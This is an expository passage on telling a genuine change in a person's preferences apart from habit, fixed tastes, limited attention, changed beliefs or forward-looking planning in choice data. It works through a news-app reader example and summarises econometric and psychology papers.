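In the population with fixed tastes and no habit, politics readers open politics with probability 0.783 each day and other readers with probability 0.217. Of those who first opened politics, 66 per cent open it again the next day, because 78 per cent of them are politics readers. An analyst who allows for two types of reader but treats the first recorded click as unrelated to type assumes that only half of them are politics readers. The analyst therefore expects 50 per cent to open politics the next day and wrongly attributes the other 16 points to habit.

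Economists call this the initial conditions problem, which Heckman covers in a companion paper, *The Incidental Parameters Problem and the Problem of Initial Conditions*. A full correction generally needs the person's entire history. In his study of married women, Heckman instead predicted their work before the sample period from measured characteristics and used the prediction in the model.

Wooldridge (2005), in *Simple solutions to the initial conditions problem*, proposes modelling the later observations conditional on the first. In the news example, the analyst would let the share of politics readers differ between people who first opened politics and people who first opened sport, and so could find the 78 per cent in the data.

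Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, find that popular shortcuts can misstate the effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and that bias is likely even in relatively long panels. Their method estimates each shopper's unseen starting state along with the model's other unknowns. It assumes that prices and purchases have settled into a long-run pattern, which is plausible for margarine but harder to defend for a news app launched last month.

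### Estimating habit and fixed tastes together

Many populations probably contain both habits and lasting differences. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2006) studies a population with a limited number of types, each with its own rule for choosing. The analyst doesn't know anyone's type and doesn't assume that the rules follow a particular formula, such as the logit.

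The argument starts from a result by Peter Hall and Xiao-Hua Zhou for two types of people without habits. Each type's probability of opening politics can differ from morning to morning. Two mornings of clicks give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns, namely the share of one type and each type's probability on each morning. Identification becomes possible with three mornings, which give seven numbers for seven unknowns.

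Kasahara and Shimotsu add observed circumstances that vary, such as whether the politics article has a photograph. In a simple case, three periods of choices are enough to identify each type's share of the population and its choice rule, if the circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough.

When yesterday's pick also affects today's, their result requires six or more periods. With a one-day habit, for example, picks on neighbouring mornings are linked, so they no longer give separate evidence about a reader's type. But the analyst can compare readers who made the same picks on the first, third and fifth mornings. Among such readers of any one type, the picks on the second, fourth and sixth mornings are independent of each other, which provides the three separate pieces of evidence that the simpler argument uses.

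All this requires the types to be permanent. If Ana can move from one type to another, her choices on the six mornings may come from several types, and the model could wrongly attribute the persistence of her current taste to habit. It also matters that the number of types is limited. According to the survey *Nonlinear panel data analysis*, the data generally only place bounds on the common parameters of a discrete-choice model when the distribution of individual differences is unrestricted.

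Two papers from 2026 show how these issues arise in recommendation. Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, adapt a model of ants, which are more likely to take a path when earlier ants have left more pheromone on it. If $R_t$ is the share of a user's past choices that went to one of two options, the probability that she chooses it next is

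$$P(\text{chooses it next} \mid R_t) = h(R_t),$$

where $h$ can be any function that never decreases. A version of $R_t$ also gives more weight to more intense choices, such as films the user rated highly.

A test of the model on MovieLens, a large set of film ratings, treated each rated film as a choice between two groups of genres. For comedy and romance, users whose earlier picks were about 16 per cent comedy had an estimated probability of 0.24 of picking comedy next, compared with 0.77 for users whose earlier picks were about 83 per cent comedy. The estimates matched later choices closely, and using the ratings as weights brought no substantial improvement.

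The model assumes that all users are identical, so it attributes the whole difference between them to their past choices. Fixed tastes would produce a similar curve. In the population with tastes of 0.783 and 0.217, readers who opened politics on three of their first ten mornings open it next with probability 0.22, and those who opened it on seven do so with probability 0.78, even though past clicks have no effect on later ones. A streaming service can still use $h$ to decide which users would like a comedy today, but it would be unwise to use it to predict how showing a user comedies for a month would change her. Sadhukhan and colleagues leave preferences that evolve over time to future work.

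A model that combines a fixed taste with an effect of history appears as an example in Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*. It comes from earlier work on Netflix by Zielnicki and colleagues. Each day a user watches one title or none. Her utility for title $j$ on day $t$ is

$$F_t(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})^\top B_j + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}\{j \text{ is recommended}\}.$$

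The vector $B_j$ describes the title, and $\gamma_j$ is the effect of recommending it. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, computes the preference vector $F_t$ from everything the user has chosen so far. $F_t$, $B_j$ and $\gamma_j$ can differ between users, but the model draws them once for each user and then keeps them fixed. Two users with the same viewing history can therefore want different things, and what each user wants can change as she watches.

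Scheid and colleagues compute the highest and lowest probabilities of a choice from a new menu that are consistent with the choices already observed, without trying to recover the distribution of these user types. The bounds allow for any mixture of types, but they take the choice rule as given. Because $F_t$ can depend on the whole history, it could fit the record of someone whose tastes drift on their own, just as a long-memory habit matches a hidden preference. The model would then wrongly predict that giving her different titles would have changed her tastes.

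### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Being given an article may affect Ana differently from choosing it. Psychologists have tested the effect of choosing since Jack Brehm's free-choice experiment in 1956. People rate a set of objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually goes up and the rejected one's goes down, a result known as spreading. The usual explanation is that turning down something attractive is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by changing their opinion of it.

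*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argues that ratings of chosen and rejected options can spread apart after a choice even when preferences are stable. Suppose Ana rates two articles 6 out of 10, but each rating is randomly one point too high or too low. Each article is then really worth 5 or 7 to her, with equal probability. Half the time the articles differ, and she picks the one worth 7. Otherwise both are worth 5 or both are worth 7, and she tosses a coin. The chosen article is therefore worth 6.5 on average and the rejected one 5.5, and her second ratings will average the same. The one-point gap appears without any change in her preferences, because her choice depends on differences that the first ratings didn't show.

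A control group can measure this bias. Its members rate the objects twice and choose only afterwards, so their choice can't have affected either rating. In the example, they would also show a one-point gap between the articles they later choose and reject. Chen and Risen ran such experiments and found spreading that choice could not have caused. If choosing has a real effect, people who choose after the first rating and before the second must show more spreading than the control group.

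Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although a narrower version holds. The theorem needs some restriction because stable preferences can also produce the opposite of spreading. Suppose Ana first rates two articles 7 and 5 when they are really worth 6.1 and 5.9 to her. She picks the first, and her later ratings average 6.1 and 5.9, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.2. When the first ratings are equal, stable preferences can't produce this opposite effect as long as her choices tend to follow her preferences and her later ratings are right on average.

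Alós-Ferrer and Shi also point out that spreading occurs in blind-choice experiments, where people pick between options they can't identify and learn afterwards what they chose. Such a choice can't reveal an existing preference, so the spreading suggests that believing one has chosen something makes it more attractive. In related experiments, researchers misled people about which of two faces they had picked, and the false feedback influenced their later preferences.

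In *Does choice change preferences*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic later tested whether merely choosing an option makes it more desirable. They used monetary lotteries with real payoffs and effectively randomised people's first choices without deceiving them. They found no support for the effect in a large preregistered online experiment. The effect may depend on what people choose between. A lottery has stated prizes and probabilities, which leaves less room to reconsider its appeal than a face or a holiday does. News articles are probably more like faces in this respect.

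## Has the preference changed, or the options the person saw?

Ana's picks can also change because the app shows her different articles, or because she notices different ones. If the app moves sport from the top of the screen to the bottom in March, she may open fewer sport articles even if she likes sport as much as before and habit doesn't affect her picks.

An analyst therefore has to separate the menu from the consideration set, which is the part of the menu that Ana notices and weighs. A log of displayed articles shows only the menu. Scrolling records or eye tracking would give some evidence of what she noticed, but a reader can look at a headline without considering the article. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose*, follow the economist Xavier Gabaix in treating such measurements as clues to consideration rather than direct records of it.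 The mix of articles can also matter, since one article may look better beside another that resembles it.

### A larger share without a stronger taste

Suppose the app offers Ana one politics article each morning, and she either opens it or closes the app, which is the default. She opens it on 60 per cent of mornings in January and 80 per cent in June.

She opened the political article on 60 per cent of mornings in January and 80 per cent in June. If she always noticed it and chose according to the logit rule, its utility exceeded that of closing the app by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in January and by $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ in June, so her taste for politics grew. But her taste may not have changed. She may have preferred the article to closing the app all along and opened it whenever she noticed it, in which case the percentages show how often she noticed it.

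Her taste may even have weakened while her share rose. If she noticed the article on two mornings out of three in January and opened it on 90 per cent of those, her share was 0.6. If she notices it every morning in June and opens it on 80 per cent of them, her share is 0.8.

These accounts differ on what would have happened in January if the app had put the article where Ana couldn't miss it. Her share would have stayed at 0.6 on the first account, risen to 1 on the second and to 0.9 on the third.

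Studying the order of Ana's picks doesn't solve the problem. We can use the three-morning argument for hidden Markov models to recover how often she opens an article in each hidden state and how often she changes state. But one state could be either a period when she likes politics or a period when she reads the screen carefully enough to find the politics articles.

### What removing an article reveals

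Varying the menu provides more evidence. Suppose there are two articles, A and C. Ana always prefers A to C and C to closing the app. She notices A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.5, independently. She opens A whenever she notices it, so with probability 0.6. She opens C only when she notices it and misses A, which has probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and she closes the app on the remaining 20 per cent of mornings. A logit model with full attention can match these shares, but it predicts different shares from the limited-attention model when the app removes C.

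| Articles offered | Limited attention: A, C, default | Logit: A, C, default |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Only A | 0.6, –, 0.4 | 0.75, –, 0.25 |
| Only C | –, 0.5, 0.5 | –, 0.5, 0.5 |

Under limited attention, Ana never opens C when she has noticed A, so removing C can't raise A's share. Under the logit rule, C's share is split between A and the default in proportion to their shares, so A's share rises to $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Removing A instead wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both predict the same shares for the remaining options.

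Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who has one fixed ranking and notices each option with its own fixed probability, whatever else is on the menu. She picks the best option she notices, or the default if she notices none. They prove that if the analyst sees choices from every possible menu, the choice probabilities determine both her ranking and the probability that she notices each option.

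The ranking comes from removals: if A's share stays the same without C, then A ranks above C. For attention, a working paper with the same title, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), gives a formula that needs only menus of two. Write $d(A,C)$ for the share of mornings on which Ana opens neither A nor C. Since she must have missed both, it equals the product of the probabilities of missing each. Suppose she notices a third article, B, with probability 0.2. Then $d(A,C) = 0.2$, $d(A,B) = 0.32$ and $d(B,C) = 0.4$, and the probability that she notices A is

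$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{d(A,B)\,d(A,C)}{d(B,C)}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.2}{0.4}} = 0.6.$$

An analyst could repeat the exercise in January and June to find out whether attention, the ranking or both had changed, provided that both stayed the same within each month and each month's log contained enough menus.

Part of the method still works if Ana's ranking also changes within the month. The formula uses only the mornings when she opens nothing, and those depend on what she notices, not on her ranking. Suppose she prefers A on half of the mornings and C on the other half. When offered both, she opens A with probability 0.45. This is halfway between 0.6, the probability if she always preferred A, and 0.3, the probability if she always preferred C, so the analyst can infer the even split. The inference fails if she is more likely to notice the kind of article she currently likes, because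 $d(A,C)$ is then no longer the product of two separate probabilities.

Evidence against the logit rule does not establish limited attention either. According to the 2012 paper, its model is a special case of random utility, in which people consider every option, but their rankings vary. Ana might notice both articles every morning and rank them as follows.

| Ranking | Share of mornings |
|---|---|
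| A, then C, then closing the app | 30% |
| A, then closing the app, then C | 30% |
| C, then closing the app, then A | 20% |
| Closing the app first | 20% |

These rankings reproduce all the limited-attention shares in the earlier table. They imply that Ana sometimes prefers closing the app to reading A, whereas under limited attention she always prefers A but sometimes misses it. Removing articles can't distinguish the two explanations. The uniqueness theorem excludes the first by assuming a single ranking, but that assumption is in doubt when preferences may change.

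### When an added article changes the choice between two others

A new option can make preferences appear to change. Suppose Ana ranks politics above cooking and cooking above sport, but sport articles have the most striking headlines. She notices politics with probability 0.4, cooking with probability 0.5 and sport with probability 0.9. When her news app offers only politics and sport, she opens politics on 40 per cent of mornings and sport on 54 per cent. If the app adds cooking, politics stays at 40 per cent and sport falls to 27 per cent, because she opens cooking on some mornings when she would otherwise have opened sport.

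Sport used to be more popular than politics, but now politics is more popular. An analyst using the logit rule would conclude that Ana's utility for politics relative to sport had grown by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. But her ranking and her probability of noticing each article haven't changed.

Random utility and the model of Manzini and Mariotti both imply that adding an option cannot raise another option's share. Marketing researchers have often found that it does. In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option after the seller adds a decoy, a similar but worse alternative. Ana might choose a sport article over a politics article, but choose the politics article when the app adds a duller one on the same subject.

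*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows that a fixed preference can explain this. Perhaps Ana prefers politics to sport but notices the good politics article only when a second one draws her attention to the subject. The paper cites a 1994 experiment by Lehmann and Pan, in which new products produced an attraction effect by changing which products people considered. In a 2009 experiment by Teppan and Felfernig, giving both of the original options a decoy led people to choose as if there were no decoys. Limited attention is consistent with this result too. Ana may instead notice every article, and the second politics article may change how she compares the other two.

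But a model has to restrict how attention depends on the menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if the probability of noticing an option can vary freely from menu to menu, their model fits any data. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. They call a rule with this property an attention filter. Under this assumption, if Ana picks $x$, and removing $y$ makes her pick something else, she must have noticed $y$ and preferred $x$ to it.

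In the decoy example, this reveals that she prefers the good politics article to the dull one, but not whether she prefers politics or sport. She may prefer politics and overlook it when there is only one politics article, or prefer sport and overlook sport when there are two politics articles. If her choices never reverse in this way, the method reveals nothing about her ranking, because she may have considered every article or only the one she opened.

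The argument compares choices from different menus, so it also works only if Ana's ranking stays the same between them. If she sees the decoy on Monday but not on Tuesday, a change of taste overnight could explain the reversal. Adding and removing the decoy at random over many mornings would help, because any effect it has on the current choice should come and go with it, while an unrelated drift in taste should not.

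### What prices can add

Researchers can sometimes use prices to distinguish attention from preference, even when the list of options stays the same. Suppose a person's insurance plan renews automatically, making it the default. In standard models where people consider every plan and a dollar matters equally whichever plan it is spent on, price effects are symmetric. A $1 rise in the default plan's price adds as much to a rival's share as a $1 rise in the rival's price adds to the default's share.

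Now suppose customers ignore the renewal unless the default plan's price, $p_0$, wakes them up, which happens with probability $\mu(p_0)$. Those who wake up weigh every plan. A rise in the default's price now has an additional effect, because it makes more people look. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl show that the asymmetry measures that effect:

$$\frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right),$$

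where $s_0$ and $s_j$ are the observed shares of the default and a rival plan. Suppose the rival has 20 per cent of customers. A $1 rise in the default's price adds 0.7 percentage points to the rival's share, and a $1 rise in the rival's price adds 0.2 points to the default's. The difference of 0.5 points is 2.5 per cent of the rival's share, so each dollar raises the probability of waking up by 2.5 per cent of its current value.

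Estimating that current value requires a further assumption, such as that everyone would consider the other options if the default became expensive enough. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove similar results for a model in which the probability that people notice each option depends on its own price, and for a model that combines the two. All these results hold only if the unmeasured influences on attention are unrelated to those on preference.

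The method can't detect inattention that doesn't respond to prices or other features. If customers have a fixed 40 per cent chance of reviewing their options, the price effects stay symmetric and the data look as if everyone considered every option. Asymmetric price effects don't prove inattention either. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) gives an example in which everyone considers every option, but responses are asymmetric because of income effects, where a price rise changes people's choices by leaving them poorer.

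The method doesn't require a panel, and consideration sets can differ between periods. An analyst could therefore apply it separately to data from January and June, even if both tastes and attention had changed, as long as prices varied enough within each month. Price changes between the two months would be much less informative, because a change in taste could produce the same difference in shares.

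To test the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl ran an experiment in which they knew which options people could consider. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked each student to make 50 choices (7,450 in total) from random subsets of ten goods sold at the university bookstore. Prices were random, and a good was more likely to appear in a subset when its price was high. Each student received the good they chose in one round and what was left of the $25. The researchers then tried to recover the students' preferences using statistical models that included only the choices and prices, without the subsets.

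| Coefficient | Known or estimated with the subsets | Logit assuming all ten goods | Consideration model, maximum likelihood | Consideration model, matching asymmetries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in utility | −0.173 | −0.054 | −0.196 | −0.157 |
| Price in the chance of appearing | 0.15 | – | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Utility of one rarely shown good | 0.368 | −1.411 | 1.465 | 0.613 |

Expensive goods appeared more often, so the ordinary logit model greatly underestimated the students' sensitivity to price. It also treated rarely shown goods as unpopular. The consideration model recovered both price effects well, but its estimates for rarely shown goods were imprecise.

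The test favoured the method because the researchers generated the subsets according to the model's own rule. It shows that the method can cope with real preferences, but not that real attention follows the rule. It also didn't test whether the method can follow a change in preferences or attention.

The same paper applies the method to Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, where more than 90 per cent of people stay with their existing plan. They may like it, find switching burdensome or never look at the others. If they were attentive and put off only by the burden of adapting to a new plan, most would opt out of an automatic switch to a cheaper one. The estimates instead indicate a high degree of inattention. Switching everyone to cheaper plans would bring negligible benefits on average, but switching only those who would save at least $300 would bring large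 benefits.

### When people notice what they like

A sports fan probably notices sport headlines more readily than other readers do. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, allow any relationship between attention and preference. They assume only that each person considers at least a known minimum number of options, which must be two or more. Because they assume so little, the data usually determine a range of possible preferences rather than a single answer.

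Suppose the menu has three articles, Ana must open one, and she always notices at least two. She can never open her least favourite, because she has always noticed something better. With 20 articles and the same minimum, she could open any except her least favourite, so her choice would reveal very little.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to households' choices of car insurance deductible. For more than three in four households, they could explain the choice only by assuming that the household had considered just some of the available deductibles. Under that assumption, a model with low risk aversion could fit the data. An analyst who assumed that everyone had considered every deductible would have had to explain these choices by the households' preferences.

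The method still works if attention changes every day, but changes in preference are hard to prove. If Ana is offered the same three articles on two mornings and opens a different one each time, she may rank both above the third and have missed one of them each morning. If she opens the third article on a later morning, no fixed ranking fits, because one of her three picks must have been her least favourite. This conclusion assumes she never opens an article by mistake.

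### Stable taste and response to circumstances

A recommender that knows the menu and has Ana's full attention may still be unable to tell her lasting taste from her response to circumstances. Wang, Gong and colleagues call this problem preference entanglement in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026). They represent a user's preference with two sets of hidden numbers, one that is supposed to be stable and one that varies with circumstances the system doesn't observe directly. A function converts both sets into a score for each item.

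Suppose Ana's lasting interest in sport is always 1, and circumstances add 0 on ordinary days and 1 during a tournament. The recommender adds the two numbers, so it scores sport 1 on ordinary days and 2 during the tournament. Another model could use that sum as its "stable" number, leave the number for circumstances unchanged, and use the stable number alone as the score. Both models would give sport the same score on any given day and predict the same clicks. But in the second model, Ana's supposedly lasting interest would double during the tournament, and an analyst might conclude that her underlying taste had changed.

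As in the linear model of Ana's ratings, any invertible change of coordinates in the hidden numbers leaves every score the same. Here, such a change can mix the response to circumstances into the part labelled stable. The scale of the hidden circumstances is also arbitrary, because the next step of the model can undo any smooth, reversible transformation of them. Wang and colleagues prove that both ambiguities remain even with unlimited data.

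They rule out most of the alternative descriptions with two restrictions. The distribution of the hidden circumstances must belong to a known family, with parameters that depend on observed features of the user. The parts of the preference that vary with the circumstances must also influence one another in a known order, through polynomials whose coefficients depend on the same features. Neither restriction is enough alone, but together they require a change in the observed features to alter the circumstances and the preference in a coordinated way, which those alternatives can't reproduce.

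This helps only if the features vary enough. With two hidden circumstances, each normally distributed with its own mean and variance, the theorem requires at least five suitably different sets of feature values. It also assumes that different preferences produce different item scores, and that the distribution of clicks determines the distribution of those scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of the clicks is not enough to guarantee the last condition.

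In simulations, the average correlation between the recovered and true hidden variables was 0.64 when the features varied enough and 0.55 when they didn't. The method also ranked items better than 13 alternatives on one synthetic and two real datasets when conditions differed from those in training. However, better rankings don't show that it correctly separated lasting tastes from passing ones.

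Even under the theorem's conditions, the circumstance-sensitive parts have no labels, and their scales are arbitrary. To apply a fitted model to new data, Wang and colleagues assume that only the mix of user features has changed and that circumstances still affect preferences in the same way. If Ana's response to tournaments has itself grown between January and June, an analyst could fit a separate model to each month, but would then need another assumption to match the parts across months and compare their sizes.

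## Has the preference changed, or what the person believes and expects?

Even with the same menu and the same attention, Ana may choose differently because her expectations have changed. She has to open an article to find out whether it is good. Suppose the app offers a long investigation every week, and she thinks each has a 50 per cent chance of being good. A good one is worth 10 to her and a bad one nothing, so opening one has an expected value of 5. By June, her choices show an expected value of 8. A good investigation may now be worth 16 to her, or it may still be worth 10 and she may now think that 80 per cent of the investigations are good. Both explanations give the same probabilities for every choice between an investigation and an article whose value she knows.

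The two accounts differ on how much Ana values an investigation she knows to be good. Suppose a friend she trusts has read this week's investigation and recommends it. It is then worth 16 to her on one account and 10 on the other, so her choices between it and familiar articles would show which account is right. But the app's log doesn't record what her friends tell her.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that choices alone are often consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Suppose some proposers maximise their own expected payoff, while others care about fairness and maximise the expected product of the two payoffs. The best offer for either type depends on which offers they think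 responders will accept.

| What the proposer believes about the chance of acceptance | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| It rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half the money | $3 | $6 |
| It rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 100% for half the money | $6 | $6 |
| It rises from 0 for an offer of nothing to 100% only for all the money | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. Experimental economists had taken such offers as evidence that people prefer fairness, but selfish proposers also make them if they expect responders to reject anything lower. A selfish proposer who once expected responders to accept half as much, but now expects them to reject anything below an even split, would double her offer and seem to have become fairer.

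Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski finds the assumption implausible. Young people deciding whether to go to college have to work out how much it would raise their earnings, and even labour economists disagree about that. If young people ignore their own ability when they forecast their earnings, an analyst who assumes they allow for it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

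Manski's remedy is to ask people for their subjective probabilities, as economists have increasingly done in surveys since the early 1990s. If Ana reports 0.5 in January and 0.8 in June, a good investigation is worth $5/0.5 = 10$ to her in January and $8/0.8 = 10$ in June, so her taste hasn't changed. Manski suggests letting people who are unsure give a range. If she says "between 0.6 and 0.8" in June, the value lies between 10 and 13.3, and the analyst can't rule out a modest change in taste. The calculation also assumes that she acts on the probabilities she reports.

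### Learning what one likes

People can also be wrong about their own tastes. Suppose Ana has never read about science. She expects science articles to be worth 0 to her on average, with a variance of 1. Her enjoyment in fact averages 2, with a variance of 1 across articles. If she updates by Bayes' rule, her estimate after $n$ articles is her total enjoyment so far divided by $n+1$. On average it rises from 0 to 1 after one article, 1.33 after two and 1.82 after ten. If her estimates follow these averages, her probability of choosing science over an article worth 1 rises from 27 per cent to 50 per cent after one article and 69 per cent after ten.

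Another reader's taste for science might itself change with each article, by random amounts with the same distribution as the changes in Ana's estimate. Her choices would have the same probabilities as Ana's, so no one could tell from any record of their choices which reader had learned and which reader's taste had changed.

Erdem and Keane (1996) built an influential model of this kind of learning in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Shoppers are unsure about the attributes of brands. They get noisy signals from using a brand and seeing its advertising, and combine them by Bayes' rule. Shoppers maximise immediate utility in one version of the model and plan ahead in the other. According to the survey *Learning Models*, the approach could account for brand loyalty and the value of information, which gives shoppers a reason to try a brand just to learn about it.

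The value of information makes single choices harder to interpret. Suppose science is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to Ana, she will learn which by reading one article, and sport is worth 0.5 for certain. If she thinks only about today, she reads sport. If she expects to use the app for ten more days, she tries science, because she gives up an expected 0.5 today for an even chance of gaining 1.5 on every later day, an expected gain of 7.5. If she dislikes it and never goes back, an analyst who ignored this motive might think she had briefly come to like science.

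As *Learning Models* points out, Bayesian updating imposes a special structure on how past choices affect present ones. For an analyst who accepts that structure, one sign of learning is that updates shrink with experience. Ana's first science article raises her estimate by 1 on average, but her tenth raises it by only about 0.02, so a large change in someone who has read science for years suggests a change in taste. This assumes that the articles haven't changed and that Ana doesn't suspect that her taste is drifting, since she would then keep giving weight to recent articles.

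A learner also raises her estimate only when an article is better than she expected, but a taste that grows through mere exposure would grow even after a disappointing one. To check this, the analyst needs a rating or some other measure of how much the reader enjoyed each article. Reviews and free samples offer another test, if they change what people believe about an option without changing how much they would enjoy it. Advertising may violate this exclusion restriction, because making a brand more glamorous can also make people enjoy it more.

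If readers' first expectations are right on average, some will learn that they like science more than they expected and others less, but the average estimate of how much they like it will stay the same. A general move towards science would then suggest that tastes had changed. Manski's doubts about correct expectations apply here too, because readers who had all underrated science would also move towards it as they learned.

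Learning can even change a person's opinion of something she hasn't tried again. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, study a consumer with fixed tastes who estimates them from everything she has consumed, by ordinary least squares. Let $x_t$ list how much of each good is in today's bundle, and let $\Delta u_t$ be the surprise, meaning the utility she experienced minus the utility she expected. Her estimates $\hat b_t$ change by

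$$\hat b_t - \hat b_{t-1} = \frac{W_{t-1}x_t}{1 + x_t^\top W_{t-1}x_t}\,\Delta u_t,$$

where $W_{t-1}$ is the inverse of the sum of $x_s x_s^\top$ over past bundles.

Suppose Ana has read one politics article, one cooking article and one newsletter that combined the two. She then reads another politics article, which exceeds her expectation by 1. The formula raises her estimate for politics by 0.4 and lowers her estimate for cooking by 0.2, because she now attributes more of her enjoyment of the newsletter to politics. An analyst would see her turn away from cooking even though she has read nothing new about it.

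Della Lena and colleagues prove that the consumer's estimates converge to her true tastes only if her experiences keep varying in every direction. An analyst needs similar variation in the log to estimate the effects of past articles, but here the consumer herself needs it to learn her own tastes. If Ana overrates politics by 0.2 and underrates cooking by 0.2, a newsletter with equal amounts of each is, on average, exactly as good as she expects. She could read it every morning without any tendency to correct either mistake. If the app then offered the two topics separately, she would start to learn and her choices would shift, although her tastes had not changed.

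A provider could exploit this even without knowing the consumer's tastes. It can slow her learning by repeating the combinations that dominate her past consumption, or make it faster by breaking them up. She learns fastest, as measured by total squared error, when she tries every good separately and equally often. These are theoretical results about a consumer who does her statistics correctly, so they show that stable choices can hide a mistaken estimate, but not how often this happens.

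### Choosing with the future in mind

Suppose Ana can read either the background to an election or a match report. The background piece may be dull, but it will help her follow tomorrow's news. Economists write the value of option $k$ in circumstances $c$ as

$$v_k(c) = u_k(c) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j\{v_j(c') + \varepsilon'_j\}\,\Big|\,c,k\Big].$$

The first term is the utility she gets now. The second is what she expects from choosing well tomorrow, in the circumstances $c'$ that today's choice helps bring about. Tomorrow's random disturbance is $\varepsilon'_j$, and the discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to tomorrow.

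If Ana picks the background piece with probability 0.73, the logit rule implies that its value to her exceeds the match report's by 1. Suppose we also know that reading it raises the value of her future, measured from tomorrow, by 2. Her enjoyment of the background piece today then exceeds that of the match report by $1 - 2\beta$. This difference is 1 if she ignores the future ($\beta = 0$), 0 if $\beta = 0.5$ and −0.8 if $\beta = 0.9$, so the same choices could mean that she likes the background piece more than the match report, equally or less.

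A change in her choices is just as ambiguous. Suppose her discount factor $\beta$ was 0.9 in January, and by June she picks the background piece only half the time. Her enjoyment of it may have fallen by 1, or $\beta$ may have fallen to 0.4. She may instead be planning to cancel her subscription, and so may now expect a future gain of only 0.89 instead of 2.

The economist John Rust showed in 1994 that choices don't identify the discount factor without further restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, treat the value equation as a set of conditions that the data must satisfy, and establish what the analyst has to fix before those conditions determine the utilities. Chen (2017), in *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables*, extends their result to people with no last period.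 The analyst must know the discount factor, the distribution of the disturbances and the utility of one option in all circumstances, and must assume that people's expectations are correct. The other utilities then follow in four steps:

1. Use the distribution of the disturbances to turn choice probabilities into differences in value. Under the logit rule, these are the log-odds.
2. Estimate from the record how circumstances change after each choice. If Ana's expectations are correct, these frequencies are also what she expects.
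3. Take the option whose utility is known, say closing the app, and solve the value equation for its total value.
4. Add the differences from the first step to get the values of the other options, then subtract the discounted future from each. What remains is its present utility.

With a different discount factor, the same steps would give different utilities that fit the choices equally well. The results also depend on the known utility. In a single choice, setting the utility of closing the app to zero only fixes the zero point, but here it means assuming that closing the app is worth the same to Ana whether or not she has already caught up with the news. Schneider warns in *Identification of Time Preferences* that this standard practice can make predictions about new policies misleading.

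Most researchers simply choose a value for the discount factor. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) recount that, until recently, most positive results identified utilities by taking the rest of the model as known. Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that an exclusion restriction, which uses a variable that affects a person's future but not her present utility, doesn't generally determine the discount factor. This result is contrary to common intuition, since only someone who cares about the future should respond to such a variable.

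To see why, suppose Ana enjoys two articles equally, but opening one of them starts a trial of another service. The trial is worth 1 to her tomorrow, but a charge the day after costs her 1, so the trial adds $\beta - \beta^2$ to the article's value. If her choices show that it adds 0.21, then $\beta$ could be 0.3 or 0.7. She may give little weight to either day ($\beta = 0.3$), or she may care about both, with the charge cancelling most of the gain ($\beta = 0.7$).

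The restriction still has testable consequences, as Abbring and Daljord also show in general. Here $\beta - \beta^2$ can't exceed 0.25, so choices implying a value of 0.5 for the trial would refute the assumptions. Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction. According to an earlier version of the 2020 paper, *Identifying the Discount Factor* (Abbring, 2016), it requires a variable that shifts expected future utility but not the "current value". The current value is a difference in expected discounted utilities, so it is hard to judge from everyday knowledge whether a variable leaves it unchanged. Schneider instead uses outside variation in the probability that a person's choice will be restricted, which can identify the discount factor without fixing the utility of any option.

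Rust's framework also assumes that the unobserved disturbances are independent from day to day, and that the record includes everything lasting about Ana's situation. A hidden preference that drifts slowly violates this assumption. If Ana knows that reading about sport will make her fonder of it, the value of a sport article today also depends on how she feels about becoming a sports fan.

### Separating goals from the way people pursue them

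These models assume that Ana pursues her goals rationally, apart from random disturbances. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their "planner" is the rule that turns a person's goals into behaviour, and it includes all her biases, mistakes and false beliefs. They prove that any goals are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

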